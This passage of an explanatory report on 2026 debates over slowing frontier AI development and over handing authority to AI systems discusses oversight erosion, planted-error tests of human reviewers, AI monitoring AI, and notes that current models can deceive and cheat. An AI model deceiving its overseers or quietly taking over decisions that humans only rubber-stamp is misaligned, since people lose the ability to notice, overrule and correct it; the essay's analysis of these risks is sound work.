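Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.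 According to Fortune's July report (2026), these would include ways to verify that a slowdown is happening. That request makes sense in a stag hunt, where each hunter is more likely to stay if he can see that the others are still there. Asking for tools instead of a slowdown also allowed people who disagreed about slowing down to sign the same letter.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a more personal answer to the argument for taking part. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which is some evidence that he meant what he said about gambling with our lives. Anthropic could presumably replace him, perhaps with someone less worried, but Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits the resignation with helping to make concern about AI safety mainstream. Another year of Coxon's work inside the company would probably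 not have done that. George could also have refused the job and told the newspapers why.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

Three days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for wanting more caution than before: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

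1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

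Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why. This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used a slowdown in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors.

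Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Like Andreessen, Huang has money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies race. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and has argued that strict rules would slow the United States down while China caught up.

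Trump's reasoning is sound if winning is worth more than cooperating and China is sure to race. He may not be certain of either, since his government has set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

Amodei answers the worry about China with export controls. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful. This could work if the American lead is large enough. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country in a race has two main priorities, refusing to slow down and slowing down its competitor. Amodei rejects the first but keeps the second, and China's Global Times accused him of trying to preserve American dominance. The United States may feel safer with export controls, but they will make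 it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

Noah Smith's doubt that governments can do more than delay AI suggests another objection, that slowing down may not be worth the trouble if people have little control over what happens. But this fatalism also undermines the case for building. Amodei's argument depends on one company having almost no influence over whether powerful AI arrives and a great deal over how it turns out. Both could be true, just as a doctor can't prevent a birth but can make it safer. But if people can't control how AI turns out either, Anthropic's work can't be justified by its good influence.

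### Who judges who is careful?

Nearly every founder of an AI company could claim to be more careful than the others. OpenAI's founders had safety concerns too, and Amodei left OpenAI to start a rival. If each new company founded by people worried about safety adds another competitor, together they may create the race that each joined to make safer.

In 2023 Anthropic offered a way to check its claim by promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone without hypocrisy, since both are reasonable in a stag hunt. But the case for preferring Anthropic to its rivals was that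 it would behave better under competitive pressure, and a promise to pause only when it is comfortably ahead gives the least protection when that pressure is greatest.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that it would notice in time. Stopping would also cost the people making the decision a great deal of money. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion.

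Outside evaluators could help, but so far the company controls what the public learns from them. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up might show others how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves everyone else relying on METR's word. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

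Willison (2026) quotes a sharper test of sincerity from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argues that a lab that really wanted to slow self-improvement would let everyone except itself use its best model for research on more advanced AI. Howard thinks this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but the second-best lab could use the model to overtake the leader. His complaint about power is still serious, because a company that keeps its best research tool to itself is asking others to trust it with a growing advantage.

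### Racing under another name?

On 30 November Amodei partly answered these objections by asking for laws. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Officials could block models whose safeguards didn't match their abilities. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic would no longer judge for itself whether it was being cautious enough.

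Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

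These are real sacrifices, but the delays are short compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks of the year and worked twice as fast as before for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. In fact, its smaller research projects are continuing. Investors seem to have noticed the speed more than the delay. After the essay appeared, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell because Amodei had mentioned how quickly Anthropic could now write its own software with Claude.

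Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, who wants a ban instead. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposal but describes Anthropic's strategy as "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top". Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a company that tries to stay ahead, whatever its reason, has to move at least as fast as the company behind it.

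Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. A pause that everyone kept would remove the first reason but not the other two. He could consistently support a short joint pause, as his company did in June, and oppose an indefinite one. But if he would reject an indefinite pause that everyone could verify, he is building AI partly because he thinks people should have it soon, not just because someone else would build it anyway. He would then have to defend building it soon to people who would rather wait.

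## Handing decisions to AI: the dispute of November 2026

Even if careful builders make powerful AI safe, people will still have to choose which decisions to leave to it. In late November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over whether to hand authority to such systems at all. Handing over authority would be a smaller change than the succession Sutton welcomes, because everyone could survive it and live in comfort.

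### What Axios reported and what Amodei answered

In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote on 25 November that it was common inside Anthropic to believe humanity should give up some of its decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her evidence came mostly from unnamed sources, who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. The phrase "some employees" leaves unclear how common the view is.

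Mills also cites a slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Garrison Lovely, writing on Obsolete, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and quotes more of it, showing that the phrase appears in brackets within a question about the company's vision for a better world. Kaplan may have been joking, and in any case an old slide is weak evidence of what the staff believe now.

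Speaking on the record, a spokesperson for Anthropic said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though only some of those who hold it think a handover would be good. This supports her sources a little, but Ball works for Anthropic's main rival and was describing a whole field.

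Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reprints. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that turning government over to it would be a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of a follow-up by Axios, adds that people familiar with the company's discussions still called the belief common. The report and the denial can both be true, since Amodei was speaking for himself and the sources were talking about his staff.

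His rivals had already taken the same position publicly. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman had said earlier that month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". He too had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

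Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took Amodei's side (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). The complaint seems fair, because all these companies sell AI that does longer and longer tasks by itself. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who had a similar complaint about Wang, who wanted the industry to leave its default path but didn't say what Meta would do instead.

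### The argument from autocracy

Amodei's reason for rejecting government by AI doesn't depend on AI governing badly. It runs as follows:

1. For thousands of years, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy.
2. Even if they were right, which he doubts, a society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.
3. Government by AI would take away legitimacy and self-determination too.
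4. People should therefore not hand government to AI, even if it would decide better.

Amodei says that the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to AI. He relies on the complaint of a citizen who asks what right someone else has to rule her. Deciding better than she would is not enough to give anyone that right, just as a financial adviser may not take over a client's savings without asking, even if the adviser would invest them better. Much of the rest of the usual case against autocrats doesn't apply to AI. Autocrats enrich their families, jail their critics and hear only good news because their officials are afraid of them, while a well-made AI might have no family, no vanity and excellent information.

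But the man may hire the adviser. Amodei's argument therefore counts more clearly against an AI or AI company seizing power than against voters choosing to hand it over.

### When automated tasks become government

Amodei thinks Axios confused handing government over to AI with letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He says automating tasks will save many lives, but he would consider limits on using AI to build its own successors and might slow some uses to give workers time to adapt. He would leave some of these decisions to governments, some to companies and some to individuals.

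People who favour a handover also start from particular tasks. According to Mills, they argue that once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should mostly stop driving, and that refusing to hand over control in medicine or disaster prevention would become just as irrational. Cars are a good case for automation because nearly everyone agrees on what makes a journey safe, and the passenger still chooses where to go. A government could not set the retirement age from statistics like these, because a higher age is worse for labourers with bad backs and better for the young workers who pay for pensions, and someone has to decide whose interests count for more.

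Amodei discussed a harder case in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. His reply to Axios defends an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but doesn't discuss the essay's passage on distributing resources.

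An AI that is given only tasks can also end up governing without anyone proposing it. Suppose an agency has 100 officers who each decide 20 disability claims a day, spending about 24 minutes on each claim. The agency then buys an AI that reads every file and recommends an answer, while the law still says that the officer decides. At first the officers reject one recommendation in ten. Reviews find that the AI was usually right, so managers ask officers to justify every rejection in writing, and later cut the staff to ten. Each officer now has 200 claims a day, with less than two and a half minutes for each, and approves every recommendation.

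If the law requires only that a claimant be "unable to work", the AI decides what that means for people with migraines or depression, in half a million cases a year. In doing so it makes policy, although nobody chose to let it. Officially, it performs a single task and a person makes every decision.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the officers have lost control, since they would also approve everything if they read each file properly and the AI were always right. The agency could find out by slipping in 50 recommendations it knows are wrong. If the officers catch 45, they are still in charge, but if they catch two, they are only signing what the AI decides. The agency should also ask whether officers suffer for saying no, and whether it could go back to deciding claims without the AI, which it probably couldn't do quickly with 90 of its officers gone. A chain of automated tasks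 becomes authority roughly when people can no longer notice bad decisions, overrule them and take the work back.

A longer chain of AIs makes each of these harder. A second AI might audit the first, a third might summarise the complaints for the minister, and a fourth might draft the new rule that she signs. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". Ministers already sign many documents they haven't read, but their officials live under the same laws as everyone else and can resign or talk to a newspaper. With AI, the same model might be working in every ministry at once.

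Anthropic's engineers may face a version of the officers' problem. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where to draw the line, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. That percentage doesn't show whether the engineers are in control, but the number of planted errors they caught might. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to receive reports on how much of this work AI companies have automated.

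### Can people stay in charge?

Ball calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, not OpenAI's, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it. Each decision to delegate can make sense, but together these decisions can leave people without control over much of civilisation, even if nobody wants that and no machine rebels. Ball despises this prospect, yet he admits that it is difficult to describe how people would stay in control alongside far superior minds.

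Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who thinks organisations drift towards a handover whatever their original goals, because the ones that embrace AI succeed. Mowshowitz himself says that every alternative to a handover he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches everything Amodei has said in public, but thinks the AI companies have no real plan for keeping people in charge and hope to find one later with AI's help.

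By Mowshowitz's account, two well-known researchers disagree. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 after leading alignment work at OpenAI, disavows the silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people should keep control and could do so by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. He grants that people will lose control on the present path. His plan requires a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

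Barak and Mowshowitz are closer than they seem, because a strict enough cap would prevent superintelligence for as long as it lasted. Either plan could also fail if a rival ignored it. A ban would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell whether an officer has really read a file. But competition doesn't always defeat oversight. Rules that make lorry drivers rest slow down every haulier, so none loses business to the others by obeying. A law that required real human review could work the same way within one country, though rival countries would need a treaty.

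Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that for the first time "the stated goal of tech is to reduce human agency". The word "stated" goes too far, since Wang says he wants everyone to have more agency. Older machines had mixed effects on agency. The washing machine gave people free afternoons, while the assembly line took away many craftsmen's say over how they worked. But AGI as OpenAI defines it would leave many people with no work that anyone needs, and so with less agency, whatever its builders intend. Teslo adds that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

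### Is self-government valuable in itself?

The journalist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times essay, asks Americans to imagine a red button. If they press it, China becomes the leading power and advances so far that they can barely follow what is happening. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they can never take control back. Klein then replaces China with AI in the same scenario.

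Someone might refuse to press the button because she doubts that the riches would last once she had no power to insist on them. That is a sensible reason, but it is about results. To see whether self-government also matters apart from its results, suppose two islands have identical laws, schools and hospitals. On one, the islanders argue and vote. On the other, an AI works out what they would have voted for and does it. If only results matter, the second island is better, because its people don't have to spend time in meetings. Yet they seem to have lost something, as a woman would if her parents chose her husband, even if they picked the man she would have chosen herself.

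John Stuart Mill gave a reason that lies somewhere between these two. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything well. He thought the despot's subjects would grow passive, because people develop their judgement by making real decisions. On this view, self-government is valuable for its effect on citizens as well as for the laws it produces. The officers who approve every claim would lose their skill in the same way.

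Ball offers two reasons of his own for keeping humans in charge. The first is that people built civilisation, so it belongs to them. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a response to the lecture behind his essay, objects that his defence gives no role to virtue or value. His claim from history is also weak because nobody alive invented writing or law, and Ball himself grants that machines which have read the human record are in some sense its heirs. His second reason is better. He doesn't lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason to lose it to a machine.

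Even if self-government is valuable in itself, it may not outweigh everything else. Amodei says that we should never sacrifice it, but few people would hold to "never" if an AI government would save millions of children whom a human one would let die. Usually the choice is less stark, because people can delegate a decision and keep the power to take it back. For example, a town can let an AI open its floodgates at three in the morning, under rules that the council wrote and can change. On Obsolete, Lovely sees some sense in handing over control where machines can better achieve what we all want, but he objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. The disability agency's case shows that a choice can become hard to reverse even when nobody meant it to be permanent.

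Keeping humans in charge doesn't guarantee self-government either. According to The Harvard Salient, Ball's remedies would restrict information about AI to a few trusted people and might include nationalising the industry. If a few officials or executives controlled superintelligences, most people would have no more say than if a machine ruled.

Voters might also choose to give up their power. In December 1851 French voters approved Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's seizure of power by more than ten to one in the official count, though much of the country was under martial law. He made himself emperor a year later, and France became a republic again only after he lost a war in 1870. An AI that governed better than any human would be much less likely to lose power that way. People who value self-government can consistently let voters lend power to an AI but not give it up permanently, because later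 generations would never get to vote on it.
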